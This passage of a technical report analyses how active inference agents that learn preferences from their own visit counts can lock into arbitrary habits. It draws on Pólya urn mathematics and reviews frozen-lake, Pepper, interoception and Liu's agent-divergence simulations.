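Suppose the agent in the house began in the attic, spent steps two and three in the hall, and then stayed in the kitchen. With pooled counts, it prefers the kitchen at every step and will go there immediately. With separate counts, it prefers the attic at step one, the hall at steps two and three, and the kitchen from step four, so it tends to repeat its route. Torresan and colleagues set intermediate goals like these by hand for some of their agents, whereas this agent would learn them from its own history.

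Separate preferences start weaker but can become sharper. After one episode, each step has only one observation, so its counts are (2, 1, 1) in some order, and the favourite leads by 0.69 nats, compared with the kitchen's lead of 0.98 with pooled counts. After ten identical episodes, the favourite at each step has 11 counts against 1, a lead of 2.40 nats, while the kitchen's pooled lead over the hall is 1.22. The separate lead is larger because the agent visits the same room at a given step in every episode, while pooling mixes the attic and hall visits into the preference at every step.

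One agent in the 2019 study learned a strict preference for the hole at time step four. The hole was three moves from the start, so this was the earliest the agent could reach it.

### An ordinary estimate used as a goal

The update is standard Bayesian statistics, and *Demonstrating the Continual Learning Capabilities and Practical Application of Discrete-Time Active Inference* (2024) sets it out for active inference agents. Suppose outcomes occur in unknown proportions θᵢ. A Dirichlet distribution with counts *c*ᵢ gives these proportions a probability density proportional to the product of the terms θᵢ^(*c*ᵢ − 1). Observing each outcome *n*ᵢ times multiplies this by the product of the terms θᵢ^*n*ᵢ. The exponents add, so the result is another Dirichlet distribution with counts *c*ᵢ + *n*ᵢ, which is the agent's update with α = 1.

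The estimate is a compromise between the starting assumption and the data. In the house, three of the 13 counts come from the equal start and ten from observation, so the estimate for the kitchen is

(3/13) × (1/3) + (10/13) × 0.7 ≈ 0.62.

The calculation assumes that the observations are independent draws from fixed proportions. Successive steps in a house are hardly independent, because an agent in the kitchen may well still be there at the next step. Treating ten steps as ten separate pieces of evidence makes the agent too confident, and setting α above 1 increases the overconfidence by counting each step more than once.

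Active inference agents routinely use the same kind of counting to learn without changing their goals. In Da Costa and colleagues' approach, the designer specifies which observations are rewards, and the agent uses its counts to learn which states produce them. The learning rules in *pymdp* also let an agent learn which states episodes begin in.

An agent that learns preferences also puts the estimate into the planning score as P(*o* | C) or P(*s* | D), a step that Bayes' rule doesn't justify. Given the assumptions, the rule supports 0.62 as an estimate of how often the agent is in the kitchen, but not as a target for how often it *should* be there. A designer could use the same counts to make the agent prefer rare outcomes. For example, using the reciprocals of 8, 3 and 2 gives preferences of about 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, so the agent would seek out the attic instead of the kitchen.

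Sajid and colleagues defend learning an agent's preferences from how often it visits each state. They treat a preference as a description of how the agent wishes to behave, which it can learn by observing itself. They say an agent that keeps falling into the hole concludes "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". This makes some sense once an agent's behaviour expresses a preference. But the agent in the house had no preference among the rooms when it spent seven of its first ten steps in the kitchen. Those steps could reflect where it started, how the rooms were connected, or what it was curious about, so they are poor evidence that it enjoys kitchens.

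The agent made the ten kitchen visits in the second episode because of the 0.62, so they aren't independent evidence for it. Someone counting the agent's movements could learn how it now behaves, but not whether it would have settled in the hall if its first ten steps had gone differently.

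## When learned preferences lock in, and why the outcome can be arbitrary

The agent in the house came to prefer the kitchen because of how it happened to spend its first ten steps. Whether later visits can undo such an accident depends largely on the choice precision, γ. To see why, suppose the house has only a kitchen and a hall, with one starting count each, and that:

- the agent makes one visit at a time and adds one count after each visit;
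- it always reaches the room it chooses;
- neither room can teach it anything, so epistemic value is zero.

Unless a source is named, the derivations and figures below are this report's own calculations. They describe this simplified agent, and realistic agents violate several of the assumptions.

### From counts to choices

With no epistemic value, a room's expected free energy is just its negative log preference:

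G(*i*) = −log P(*i* | C) = −log(*c*ᵢ / total).

The agent chooses each room with a probability proportional to exp(−γG). The total is the same for both rooms, so it cancels, which leaves

P(choose room *i*) ∝ exp(γ log *c*ᵢ) = *c*ᵢ^γ.

The choice precision γ is now an exponent on the counts. After one visit to the kitchen, the counts are (2, 1), so the agent returns to the kitchen with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 at γ = 1 and 2²/(2² + 1²) = 4/5 at γ = 2.

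Mathematicians call this process a reinforced urn. In the original version, named after George Pólya, someone draws a ball at random from an urn holding one red and one black ball, then puts it back with another ball of the same colour. The number of balls of each colour grows in the same way as the agent's visit counts at γ = 1. Other values of γ correspond to nonlinear urns, in which the chance of drawing a colour depends on a power of its count. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) reviews both kinds, including the work of the economist W. Brian Arthur, who, with Ermoliev and Kaniovski, used such urns to explain why one technology takes over a market.

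### Below, at and above a choice precision of 1

Suppose the kitchen has 60 per cent of a large number of counts. At γ = 0.5, the agent visits the kitchen next with probability 0.55, which is less than 0.60, so the kitchen's share tends to fall toward half. At γ = 2, the probability is 0.69, so the share tends to grow. At γ = 1, the probability is exactly 0.60, so the share has no tendency to grow or fall.

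| γ | Chance of repeating the first visit | Chance of never visiting the other room | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 0 | Visits even out |
| 1 | 67% | 0 | Shares settle at a random value |
| 1.5 | 74% | 22% | One room eventually takes every visit |
| 2 | 80% | 54% | One room eventually takes every visit |
| 3 | 89% | 82% | One room eventually takes every visit |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | One room eventually takes every visit |

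When the exponent γ is below 1, the effects of early accidents fade, but this can be very slow. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, report that for exponents between 0.5 and 1 the imbalance after *n* visits shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, halving the imbalance takes about a thousand times as many visits. Someone who watched such an agent for a few hundred visits could easily mistake the imbalance for a lasting preference.

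At γ = 1, the shares settle at a value that differs from agent to agent. The first two visits both go to the kitchen with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and both go to the hall with the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one visit to each. So zero, one and two kitchen visits are equally likely, and the same is true of every possible total after any number of visits. Pemantle gives the general result that the final share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent is as likely to end up making between 90 and 100 per cent of its visits to the kitchen as between 45 and 55 per cent. Pemantle notes that economists often call this random settling "lock-in" too. In the narrower sense used here, lock-in happens only when γ > 1, because at γ = 1 the agent never stops visiting either room.

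When γ is above 1, the agent can stop exploring after a single visit. At γ = 2, an agent that has been to the kitchen once returns with probability 4/5, then 9/10, then 16/17, and so on. The chance that it never visits the hall is the product of all these probabilities, about 0.54. At γ = 1, the probabilities are 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, and their product after *n* more visits is 2/(*n* + 2). This falls to zero as *n* grows, so the agent is certain to visit the hall eventually.

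The other 46 per cent of agents at γ = 2 do switch at least once, but they also lock in later. A proof that Pemantle credits to Herman Rubin explains why:

1. Give each room an alarm clock. Once the room's count reaches *k*, its clock waits for a random time that averages 1/*k*^γ and then rings, and each ring stands for a visit. If the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the order of the rings has exactly the same probabilities as the agent's choices.
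2. At γ = 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to 1.64. Each clock therefore rings infinitely often within a finite time.
3. One clock gets through its infinite series of rings first. By then the other has rung only a finite number of times, so after some point every visit goes to the same room.

At γ = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without bound, so neither clock ever finishes and both rooms keep receiving visits. The sum is finite only when γ is above 1, so the long-run behaviour changes there.

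### How much depends on the first visit

The rooms are identical and the first choice is a coin toss, yet at γ = 2, 88 per cent of agents settle permanently on the room they entered first. This figure is higher than 54 per cent because many agents visit the other room a few times and then come back. At γ = 1, 75 per cent of agents eventually make most of their visits to the room they entered first. Two identical agents in the same house can therefore develop opposite preferences, and these preferences are arbitrary because neither reflects anything about the rooms.

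Slower learning reduces the spread at γ = 1. If each visit adds α counts instead of one, the share of agents that end up making more than 90 per cent of their visits to a single room is:

- 0.2 per cent at α = 0.2;
- 20 per cent at α = 1;
- 81 per cent at α = 10.

An agent can have a large effective α without anyone intending it. If it picks a room and stays there for a ten-step episode, that one choice adds ten counts, which has the same effect as α = 10. By contrast, *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) covers urns that receive many balls at once, with each ball assigned to a bin independently. Every bin then keeps a substantial share when the exponent is 1, but one bin gets all but a negligible number of balls when it is above 1. So updating once per episode doesn't prevent one outcome from taking over when γ is above 1.

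When γ is above 1, larger starting counts delay lock-in, but if they are equal, each room still wins half the time, so the outcome is no less arbitrary. Slightly unequal starting counts can make one room much more likely to win. A formula that Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote from earlier work implies that, at γ = 2, the kitchen wins about 84 per cent of the time if it starts with 104 counts against the hall's 96, and about 97 per cent of the time if it starts with 108 against 92.

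Suppose the kitchen really is better, and the designer gives it a permanent bonus of 0.69 nats on top of the learned preference. The bonus doubles the kitchen's odds at γ = 1 and quadruples them at γ = 2. Gottfried and Grosskinsky's results then give a different outcome in each regime. At γ = 0.5, the agent settles into two kitchen visits for every hall visit. At γ = 1, the kitchen's share always approaches 100 per cent, although the agent never gives up the hall completely. At γ = 2, the winner is still random, and about 5 per cent of agents lock into the hall. Arthur similarly concluded that an inferior technology can end up with a monopoly in a market.

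Agents also vary widely in when they lock in. At γ = 2 with equal starting counts, about 8 per cent of agents visit the losing room at least nine times, and about 0.8 per cent visit it at least 99 times. The average number of visits to the losing room is infinite, because the share of agents that reach a given number of visits falls too slowly as that number rises. A test that ends after a few dozen visits will therefore misjudge some agents.

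*Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) finds that if one outcome has a much larger exponent than the other and takes over late, the one with the smaller exponent tends to receive most of the early visits, then abruptly receives none. This pattern could appear in an agent whose exponents differ between outcomes, but it shouldn't appear in the agent in the house, which applies the same exponent to both rooms.

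### When the preference outweighs curiosity

Now suppose the agent could learn something in the hall. As before, an agent that always picks the best plan goes there only while the information is worth more than the kitchen's lead in log preference, log(*c*_kitchen / *c*_hall). That lead can grow without limit, but learning the answer to a question with *m* equally likely answers is worth at most log *m* nats.

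If the agent can gain 2 nats of information in the hall, it stops going there when the kitchen has more than e², or about 7.4, times as many counts. If someone keeps the hall shut while the agent makes seven visits to the kitchen, the counts are 8 for the kitchen and 1 for the hall, and the agent won't go into the hall when the door opens. More generally, the agent ignores a question with *m* equally likely answers once its favourite room has more than *m* times as many counts as the other room.

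The logarithm grows slowly, so a large amount of information can keep attracting the agent for a long time. To outweigh 5 nats, the kitchen's count must be 148 times the hall's, and to outweigh 10 nats it must be about 22,000 times the hall's. But if reaching the information means spending four steps in places that each have only the hall's count, the preference gap counts four times, and a ratio of e^0.5, or 1.65, is enough to outweigh 2 nats. It therefore takes a much weaker preference to keep the agent from distant information than from information next door.

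The cut-off is less sharp for agents that don't always pick the best plan. Suppose the kitchen has 100 counts, the hall has one, and the 2 nats remain available until the agent collects them. An agent that always picks the best plan never visits the hall. At γ = 2, about 42 per cent of agents eventually do, and at γ = 1 all of them do. The information multiplies the odds of visiting the hall by a constant, e^(2γ). This can't change whether the agent eventually visits only the kitchen, but it makes the agent more likely to see the hall before that can happen.

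Visiting the hall to collect the information doesn't remove the kitchen's lead, either. The visit adds one count to the hall, and once the agent has the information, it no longer has that reason to go there.

### Places that are hard to leave

Counting steps rather than decisions favors places where the agent gets stuck. Suppose the house has a cellar instead of a hall, and the cellar door jams, so every visit lasts five steps. The agent adds five counts for each decision to go to the cellar and one for each decision to go to the kitchen.

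After one trip to the cellar, the cellar's count is 6 and the kitchen's is 1. At γ = 2, the agent then chooses the cellar again with a probability of 36/37, or 97 per cent. If its first trip is to the kitchen instead, it chooses the kitchen again only 80 per cent of the time. Overall, 71 per cent of agents lock into the cellar, although it is no better than the kitchen.

Choosing less strictly makes this worse, because less strict agents keep trying both rooms and each visit to the cellar adds five counts. At γ = 2, some agents avoid the cellar because early chance visits lock them into the kitchen. At γ = 1, a theorem in Pemantle's survey implies that the cellar's count grows roughly as the fifth power of the kitchen's, so every agent ends up with nearly all its counts in the cellar. Even at γ = 0.5, where agents would split their visits evenly between equal rooms, the cellar ends up with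 25 times as many counts as the kitchen.

Nearly identical agents end up in the same place, so the resulting preference isn't arbitrary. But they end up there because the cellar was difficult to leave. A designer who sees a group of agents converge on one state can't conclude that the state is useful to them.

### What the agent stops learning

An agent that is still learning its world model has another source of narrowing. As its preference strengthens, it visits fewer states, so its model of the others stays close to its initial form. If that model is poor, the agent can miss a reason to visit them.

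Suppose a sign in the hall shows which of two equally likely layouts the house has, and it is right 95 per cent of the time. Reading it gives an average of 0.49 nats of information. An agent that has barely visited the hall may still believe the sign is right only 60 per cent of the time, and so expect to gain just 0.02 nats. If the agent always picks the best plan, an accurate model of the sign would make it stop visiting the hall when the kitchen has 1.64 times as many counts as the hall. With its poor model, it stops at a ratio of 1.02, and without further visits it can't discover its mistake.

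An agent doesn't always avoid places it understands poorly. A novelty bonus or a preference over states can make them more attractive, so whether the agent seeks or avoids them depends on which of these terms its planner includes.

*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that preferences affect what a model learns. (Interoception is sensing the body's internal condition.) The paper describes a simulated agent on a six-by-six grid with one food tile and one water tile. The agent's food and water levels fell by one at every step. Standing in water restored its water level but used up oxygen, which recovered only on land, and the agent died if any of the three levels crossed a lethal limit. It started with the map and a model of how its body changed, but had to learn, using Dirichlet counts, how its noisy bodily signals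 related to its actual hunger, thirst and oxygen levels.

The study compared four versions of this agent. One had fixed preferences and divided its sensory precision equally among the three needs. Another received a clearer signal about whichever need seemed most urgent, at the expense of the other two. A third raised its preference for food or water as it became hungrier or thirstier, and the last did both. Across 11 layouts and eight random seeds, they survived for the following fractions of a 120-step episode:

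| Version | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Fixed preferences, equal precision | 0.56 |
| Clearer signal about the urgent need | 0.83 |
| Changing preferences | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.94 |

The benefit of changing preferences alone was uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval running from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.27. The effect on learning was clearer. In a separate run of 30 episodes, agents with changing preferences experienced a smaller fraction of the possible bodily levels than agents with fixed ones, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Grimbly and colleagues measured a model's quality by the probability it gave to the correct signal at each level. Averaged over all levels, this probability was 0.02 to 0.04 lower in the agents with changing preferences, because they had experienced fewer levels. On the levels they had experienced, it was about 0.008 higher.

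The preferences never entered the learning rule, and these agents had no novelty bonus, so the difference must have come from where the agents went because of their preferences. In a later experiment on 72 new layouts, changing preferences also narrowed the range of bodily levels the agents experienced. The average survival benefit was 0.08, but there was almost none on the 24 layouts the researchers had classed as difficult, where they had expected it.

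This supports only one part of the loop, because Grimbly and colleagues set the preferences from bodily need rather than from past visits. Thirst draws the agent to water, but drinking then weakens the preference. When an agent learns preferences by counting past visits, another visit does not weaken them in this way. The narrowing was also small, and some of it was probably useful, because these agents kept their needs further from the lethal limits. Having a vague model of near-starvation may be a reasonable tradeoff if the agent rarely starves as a result.

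### Where realistic agents differ from the urn

Grimbly and colleagues left γ at 1, the default in the pymdp software. For the simple agent in the house, this value is exactly on the boundary between random shares and lock-in. Longer plans can move an agent into lock-in. If the agent must commit to one room for three steps, the plan's score includes the log preference three times, so γ = 1 has the same effect on its choice as an exponent of 3. If it can switch rooms freely at every step, the exponent for each choice stays at 1. A designer therefore can't tell from γ alone which regime an agent is in. Agents that infer γ as they go could move between regimes.

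An agent that samples its preference at random, as the main text on Pepper describes, chooses less rigidly but can still lock in. With counts of (2, 1), a randomly drawn preference favours the kitchen three times out of four. Each further kitchen visit halves the chance that a draw will favour the hall. An agent that draws a new preference before every visit and always follows it has a 58 per cent chance of never leaving its first room, slightly higher than for an agent with γ = 2. Pepper learns its preferences with a frozen world model, so any narrowing that Sajid and colleagues observed can't be due to the model deteriorating through lack of visits.

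Unreliable actions weaken lock-in. Suppose that on 10 per cent of moves the agent ends up in the room it didn't choose, and that its model includes this risk. At γ = 2, the agent then settles into making about 86 per cent of its visits to its favourite room, instead of all of them. Chance still decides which room becomes the favourite, but the agent keeps gaining experience of the other. If more than about 15 per cent of moves go wrong, its visits even out between the two rooms.

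At γ = 1, even very rare errors eventually remove the arbitrary result in theory. Pemantle discusses an urn that gains 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour. The share of each colour still converges to one half, but the formula for the rate of convergence implies that halving an imbalance takes about 2^500 times as many draws. No agent would run long enough to benefit, so the long-run proof, though correct, isn't useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent that runs for only 50 episodes.

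Most environments also restrict where the agent can go next. An agent on a grid can't choose from all the squares at every step, and it has to cross some squares to reach others, which adds to the counts of the squares it crosses. A closer mathematical model is the vertex-reinforced random walk, in which a walker moves to a neighbouring point with a probability that depends on how often it has visited that point. Pemantle points out that this process doesn't reduce to a set of separate Pólya urns, because what happens at one point affects the others. The urn results explain why such an agent might narrow its range, but its behaviour may change at different values of γ than in the urn model.

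Finally, the urn never loses a ball, which amounts to assuming that the agent never forgets a visit. An agent that forgets old visits keeps its total small enough for new ones to affect its preferences, and an environment that moves its outcomes around can force the agent into visits it wouldn't have chosen. Either can break a habit that would be permanent in the two-room house.

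## What preference-learning agents came to prefer in simulations

If the urn calculations are a good guide, a counting agent's first experiences can determine what it later prefers. Few simulations address this directly. The earliest is the frozen-lake study by Sajid and colleagues, published as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2021.

In the preference-learning part of that study, every outcome started with a count of 1, so the agents had no reason to favour the Frisbee. Each episode lasted up to 15 moves. The hole and the Frisbee were on absorbing squares, so an agent that entered either square stayed there and kept observing the same score until the moves ran out. Sajid and colleagues ran this set-up 10 times and report that some agents met the hole first, fell into it repeatedly and came to prefer it, while others kept finding the Frisbee and came to prefer that.

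Much depends on chance because of the lake's shape. The squares are numbered 1 to 9 in rows of three, and the agent starts on square 1. Squares 6 and 8, which hold the hole and the Frisbee, are both three moves away, and flipping the grid along its diagonal swaps them. The agent learns the layout on its first trip to either square and remembers it in the next episode, so from then on only the counts distinguish the two.

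Sajid and colleagues define every square except the hole as safe, so the hole-seeking agents drifted toward something familiar but unsafe by the designers' standard. The result is harder to interpret as a drift toward the predictable. The hole and the Frisbee's square are both perfectly predictable once an agent is there, so predictability can't explain why some agents chose one and some the other.

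### How much one fall is worth

Absorbing squares make the counts grow quickly. An agent that enters the hole at time step 4 of 15 observes it 12 times in that episode. If the agent pooled its counts, as Pepper does, a single fall would leave it with 13 counts for a negative score, 4 for a neutral one and 1 for a positive one, and its preference for the hole would already be 0.72.

The agents in the 2019 study kept separate counts for each time step. After one fall, every step from the fourth onward has 2 counts for the hole and 1 for each alternative, so the hole leads the Frisbee by 0.69 nats per step. How much this affects the next episode depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Ignoring plans that reach neither square, the odds at γ = 1 are:

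| Steps of the plan spent on the absorbing square | Hole's lead over the Frisbee | Odds of choosing the hole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 nats | 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 2.08 nats | 8 to 1 |
| 12 | 8.32 nats | 4,096 to 1 |

Sajid and colleagues give example plans that are three moves long, just enough to reach the square at step 4. With plans like these, one fall tilts the agent toward the hole without committing it, much as one draw tilts the urn at γ = 1. Replanning on the way strengthens the tilt, because each new plan reaches one step further. An agent that planned to the end of the episode would almost never try the Frisbee after a single fall.

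It also matters whether the agent has learned to prefer the hole or the square the hole is on. The published agents count scores, not squares, so they prefer a negative score wherever they can get one. Their model contains both layouts, so if the hole and the Frisbee changed places, they could work out what had happened and follow the hole. An agent that counted squares would keep going to the old square, where the Frisbee would now be. The hole and the Frisbee did change places in the 2019 study, but only for agents that weren't learning preferences.

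### Exploring first, then going straight to the hole

In another 10 runs, the agents learned about the lake and learned preferences at the same time. At first, the novelty bonus made every square attractive. After five trials, the agents had stopped exploring and went straight to the hole.

The starting counts for each score, 5 in the model and 1 in the preferences, help explain why the preference prevailed so quickly. With three possible scores, one observation raises the model's estimate for the observed score from 0.33 to 6/16, or 0.38, and the preference for it from 0.33 to 2/4, or 0.50.

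By comparison, agents that learned only about the lake were still taking new routes in the four episodes after their first. This suggests that the preference ended the exploration, although the comparison covers only a few episodes. An agent in a lake that never changes eventually runs out of things to learn, and Sajid and colleagues expect their agent with permanently flat preferences to lose its purposeful behaviour over time for this reason. Exploration would therefore have faded in both cases, but learning preferences ended it sooner and determined where the agent went afterwards.

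Sajid and colleagues first cite a figure from these runs as showing that the agent has learned to hide in holes, but then say the same figure shows that it strongly prefers the goal. Either preference can develop, so each description is plausible, but they can't both be right about the same agent.

### Ten runs without a tally

Sajid and colleagues don't report how many of the 10 preference-learning agents became hole-seekers and how many became Frisbee-seekers. They also don't make clear whether they arranged which square an agent met first or left it to chance. They illustrate both outcomes with single trajectories and charts of the underlying counts.

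Without a tally, it is hard to know how surprising the trajectories are. As a baseline, agents with permanently flat preferences scored an average of 50 out of 100 over 200 runs of 500 episodes each, which means they reached the Frisbee in half of their episodes and continued to do so. An agent that chose afresh between the two squares each time would go to the hole in five consecutive episodes about 3 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of 10 such agents would do so is 27 per cent. One picture of an agent that keeps going back to the hole would therefore be weak evidence.

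Few people who accept the set-up would doubt that it can produce agents that seek out holes, because the mechanism is fully specified and the counts accumulate exactly as the arithmetic requires. But the runs can't establish how often this happens. Even if all 10 agents had settled on the first square they reached, the true proportion could be as low as 74 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

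The standard of success also doesn't show whether an agent settled on good behaviours. Sajid and colleagues count an agent as successful if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and keeps to it, whether or not those behaviours bring any reward. A hole-seeker therefore passes as easily as a Frisbee-seeker, and only an agent that didn't settle would fail.

### Pepper on a lake that changes

The 2021 Pepper study tested the idea in a harder setting, with agents that saw images. On the frozen lake, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues ran 10 agents for 50 episodes of 50 steps, at five levels of volatility from a static lake to 100 per cent. By the end, each agent had 2,500 steps of experience to count, far more than the agents in the 2019 study had when they started going to the hole.

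On the static lake, the agents ended up occupying a small patch. The counting loop should produce this narrowing. Exploration increased with volatility up to 50 per cent, then declined. At 100 per cent, the agents had returned to fixed habits, this time with two preferred locations.

Agents in volatile environments stayed uncertain and kept exploring only at intermediate levels of volatility, and those at 100 per cent were not the most exploratory. The study's abstract leaves out this limit. It says that agents in a constant environment become confident about their preferences, while agents in a volatile one keep exploring because they stay uncertain.

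The decline may occur because a lake that changes as often as possible is regular in its own way. Every stretch of the agent's experience then contains much the same mixture of situations, so its counts can settle as steadily as on a static lake, but on a mixture. Two preferred locations would fit this explanation. At intermediate levels, a long spell with one layout could build up a preference that the next layout makes hard to satisfy, and the agent would have to look around again. This is speculative, and the pattern could have other causes. With only five levels, the true peak could lie anywhere between the levels on either side of 50 per cent.

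### What else could have kept the agents exploring

The static condition also differed from the others in fixing the agent's starting position. An agent that always starts in the same place will visit the surrounding squares more often, whatever it prefers. Suppose an agent with no preferences moves left or right at random along a row of five squares, staying put when a move would take it off the end, and each episode lasts five steps. If it always starts at the left end, it spends more than 80 per cent of its time on the two squares nearest that end. If it starts on a random square each time, it spends 40 per cent of its time there.

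Episodes of 50 steps give an agent more time to move away from the start, which should weaken the effect. But a counting agent can also strengthen it, because extra visits near the start become a preference for staying there. The small patch on the static lake could therefore be due partly to the unchanging layout and partly to the fixed start, and the results don't show how much each contributed. Separating them would require two more conditions, a static lake with varied starts and a volatile lake with a fixed one.

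Sajid and colleagues also ran a comparison agent that didn't learn preferences, and it too explored more as volatility rose. Volatility must therefore encourage exploration in some way that doesn't depend on learned preferences. A changing lake keeps presenting the agent with situations it hasn't resolved, which would be enough to give some plans extra epistemic value. Isolating the contribution of preference learning would require subtracting the comparison agent's exploration from the learning agent's at each level of volatility. Only a change in that difference as volatility rose would be evidence that volatility increases exploration by keeping preferences unsettled.

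The term "preference uncertainty" is also ambiguous here. It could mean that the agent's preference is spread over many outcomes, or that the agent is unsure what its preference is. Counting reduces the second kind of uncertainty but not necessarily the first. Suppose α = 1 and an agent divides its time equally between two places. After one episode of 50 steps, its preference for each is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.07. After 50 episodes, the preference is still 0.5, but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.01. The agent is now almost certain of a preference that is as evenly spread as two outcomes allow. If episodes are equally long, the total number of counts rises by the same amount per episode at every level of volatility, so in an agent that never forgets, volatility can indefinitely sustain only the spread.

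In the version of Pepper that learns preferences over reward categories, preferences became concentrated in every condition, even the volatile ones. This is probably because there are so few categories, as described earlier. A strong preference for neutral tiles hardly restricts where the agent goes, so the counts can be concentrated without the behaviour being narrow. A designer who monitored only the counts couldn't tell an agent that roams from one that doesn't move.

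The results for preferences over hidden states are therefore more informative. The theory predicts the narrowing on the static lake, and the peak at 50 per cent wouldn't have been expected from the simple two-room urn. But testing the abstract's explanation, that volatility sustains exploration through uncertain preferences, still requires a comparison that holds the starting position constant and accounts for volatility's effect on agents with no learned preferences.

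### Facing the wall

Sajid and colleagues also tested Pepper in TileWorld, a three-dimensional environment in which agents see the scene from where they stand. They tested only three agents. Some of the behaviour that emerged closely resembled the dark room, with agents standing and facing grey walls.

This could be a drift toward the trivially predictable, since a blank wall is about as predictable as a view can be. It could equally be a drift toward the familiar. A plain grey wall looks much the same from many positions, so a network that compresses images into categories may well put all those views in the same category. The wall would then have the same advantage over more varied views as the dark room had over the garden.

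The planning score could also contribute. The version of Pepper with preferences over hidden states penalises ambiguity, and a featureless wall makes the next image easy to predict. That penalty applies before the agent has learned any preference, so if it were responsible, an agent without preference learning should also end up at the wall. If the counts were responsible, copying them into a new agent should send that agent to the wall too. A designer would need to change the planning score in the first case and the counting in the second.

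Three agents are too few to show how common the behaviour is. Even if all three had finished in front of a wall, the result would be compatible with as few as 37 per cent of such agents doing so. The experiment does show that the dark-room problem isn't confined to small grids. An agent with rich visual input and no instruction to avoid novelty can still end up with almost nothing to look at.

### Follow-up work on the lake

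A later chapter, *Active inference preference learning and adaptive behaviour*, again uses a modified frozen lake with no reward signal and a fixed model of the environment. As before, agents in a static lake became confident about how they behave and acted accordingly, while volatile conditions led to uncertain preferences and exploration. The chapter describes the agents' behaviour as adaptive "under appropriate levels of volatility", which fits a peak at intermediate levels better than the Pepper abstract does. Because it reports the same contrast in the same kind of lake, it adds less than a test in a new environment would.

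The chapter also claims that agents learn context-dependent preferences, such as wearing a raincoat in the rain and taking it off indoors, but whether they do depends on what they count. Suppose an agent wears a raincoat on 70 rainy occasions and goes without one on 30 indoor occasions. If it counts only whether it is wearing the coat, it will prefer wearing it by 70 to 30, even indoors. To learn this context-dependent preference, it has to count "coat in the rain" and "no coat indoors" as separate outcomes, or keep a separate tally for each context.

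A brief search found no independent replication of the hole-seeking or Pepper results and no larger test of either since 2021. Torresan and colleagues left preference learning to future work, along with a comparison between preferences over states and preferences over observations in agents that use deep learning. Pepper's two versions come close to this comparison, but on a small scale.

### Identical agents with different dispositions

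More recent evidence comes from outside active inference. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, simulates groups of five agents that start out identical and develop different dispositions. The agents have a similar feedback loop, in which what an agent does changes what it is inclined to do next, but they don't count visits or compute expected free energy.

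Each agent is in one of four states: calm, alert, impulsive or pessimistic. Each state has a fixed level of cooperativeness, risk-taking and expressiveness. Each agent has a table of the probabilities of moving between states. All five agents start with the same table, which gives a 65 per cent chance of staying in the current state. Each agent also has a "need", a set of proportions for the same three traits. The proportions start equal and then drift at random, separately for each agent, to represent a personal history.

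At every step the agent checks how well its current state fits its need:

*r* = cos(state, need) − 0.80 + noise.

The cosine is 1 when the state and the need have their traits in the same proportions, and lower when the proportions differ. The agent changes its preference *V* for that state by 0.05 × tanh(2*r*), so a good fit raises the preference and a bad fit lowers it. The higher a state's *V*, the more likely the agent is to move to it from any other state.

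An agent's disposition should in principle reflect its needs, but the threshold of 0.80 initially excludes none of the four states. The three needs start out equal, which gives cosines of 0.88 for calm, 0.98 for alert, 0.93 for impulsive and 0.97 for pessimistic, so a visit to any state tends to strengthen the preference for it. For a while the agents behave much like counting agents, although a visit to the alert state counts about twice as much as a visit to the calm one. As the needs drift, the threshold becomes more selective. If an agent's need shifted entirely to cooperativeness, only the calm state would still exceed it. The final dispositions probably reflect both early chance and later fit with needs, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

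Liu ran 30 groups for 600 steps each. The agents' transition tables became much more rigid, rising from 0.25 to an average of 0.84 on a scale where 0 means the next state is completely random and 1 means it is certain. Groups of five ended up with an average of 2.8 different dominant dispositions. If each agent had independently picked one of the four states at random, the average would have been 3.05, so the variety is about what chance would produce.

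Agents also differed in when they settled on a dominant disposition. In one group that Liu examines closely, an agent became predominantly impulsive at step 7 and stayed that way. Another changed its dominant disposition twice and reached its final one only at step 508. The run ended 92 steps later, so that disposition may not have been permanent.

The comparison with the control group is much less informative than its statistics make it seem. The control agents calculated *r* at every step but never used it to change *V*, so their transition tables stayed identical and the distance between them was zero in every run. The learning agents' average distance was 1.91 (the maximum is 2.83). The difference between the groups has an enormous effect size and a tiny p-value, but the design guaranteed both because the control agents couldn't change. A more informative control would let the agents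 learn but give all five the same drifting need, which would show how much of the divergence comes from different histories and how much from chance visits.

Liu also varied the learning rate, with 10 groups at each setting, and this says more about how the loop behaves:

| Learning rate | Distance between agents | Rigidity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.07 | 0.37 |
| 0.025 | 1.91 | 0.76 |
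| 0.05 | 1.99 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 2.04 | 0.84 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the agents had grown fairly different from one another but were still flexible. Raising the rate above 0.025 made little further difference. Because every run stopped at 600 steps, the table can't show whether the slow learners were settling into looser dispositions or would have reached the same rigid ones with more time.

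The simulation doesn't support the paper's claim that the differences are a product of social comparison. Each agent keeps a running average of the group's behaviour, but that average never enters the formula for *r* or the update to *V*, so the other four agents have no effect on what the fifth comes to prefer. The simulation supports the narrower claim that a feedback loop and separate random histories are enough to make identical agents diverge without any contact between them.

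### An entrenched disposition that gave way

One of Liu's experiments tests whether a settled agent can change. After 300 steps, Liu changed the simulation so that every visit to an agent's dominant state lowered the agent's preference for it. All 150 agents abandoned the state and settled on another, with a median delay of 152 steps. They spent 94 per cent of their time in the original dominant state before the change and 6 per cent afterwards.

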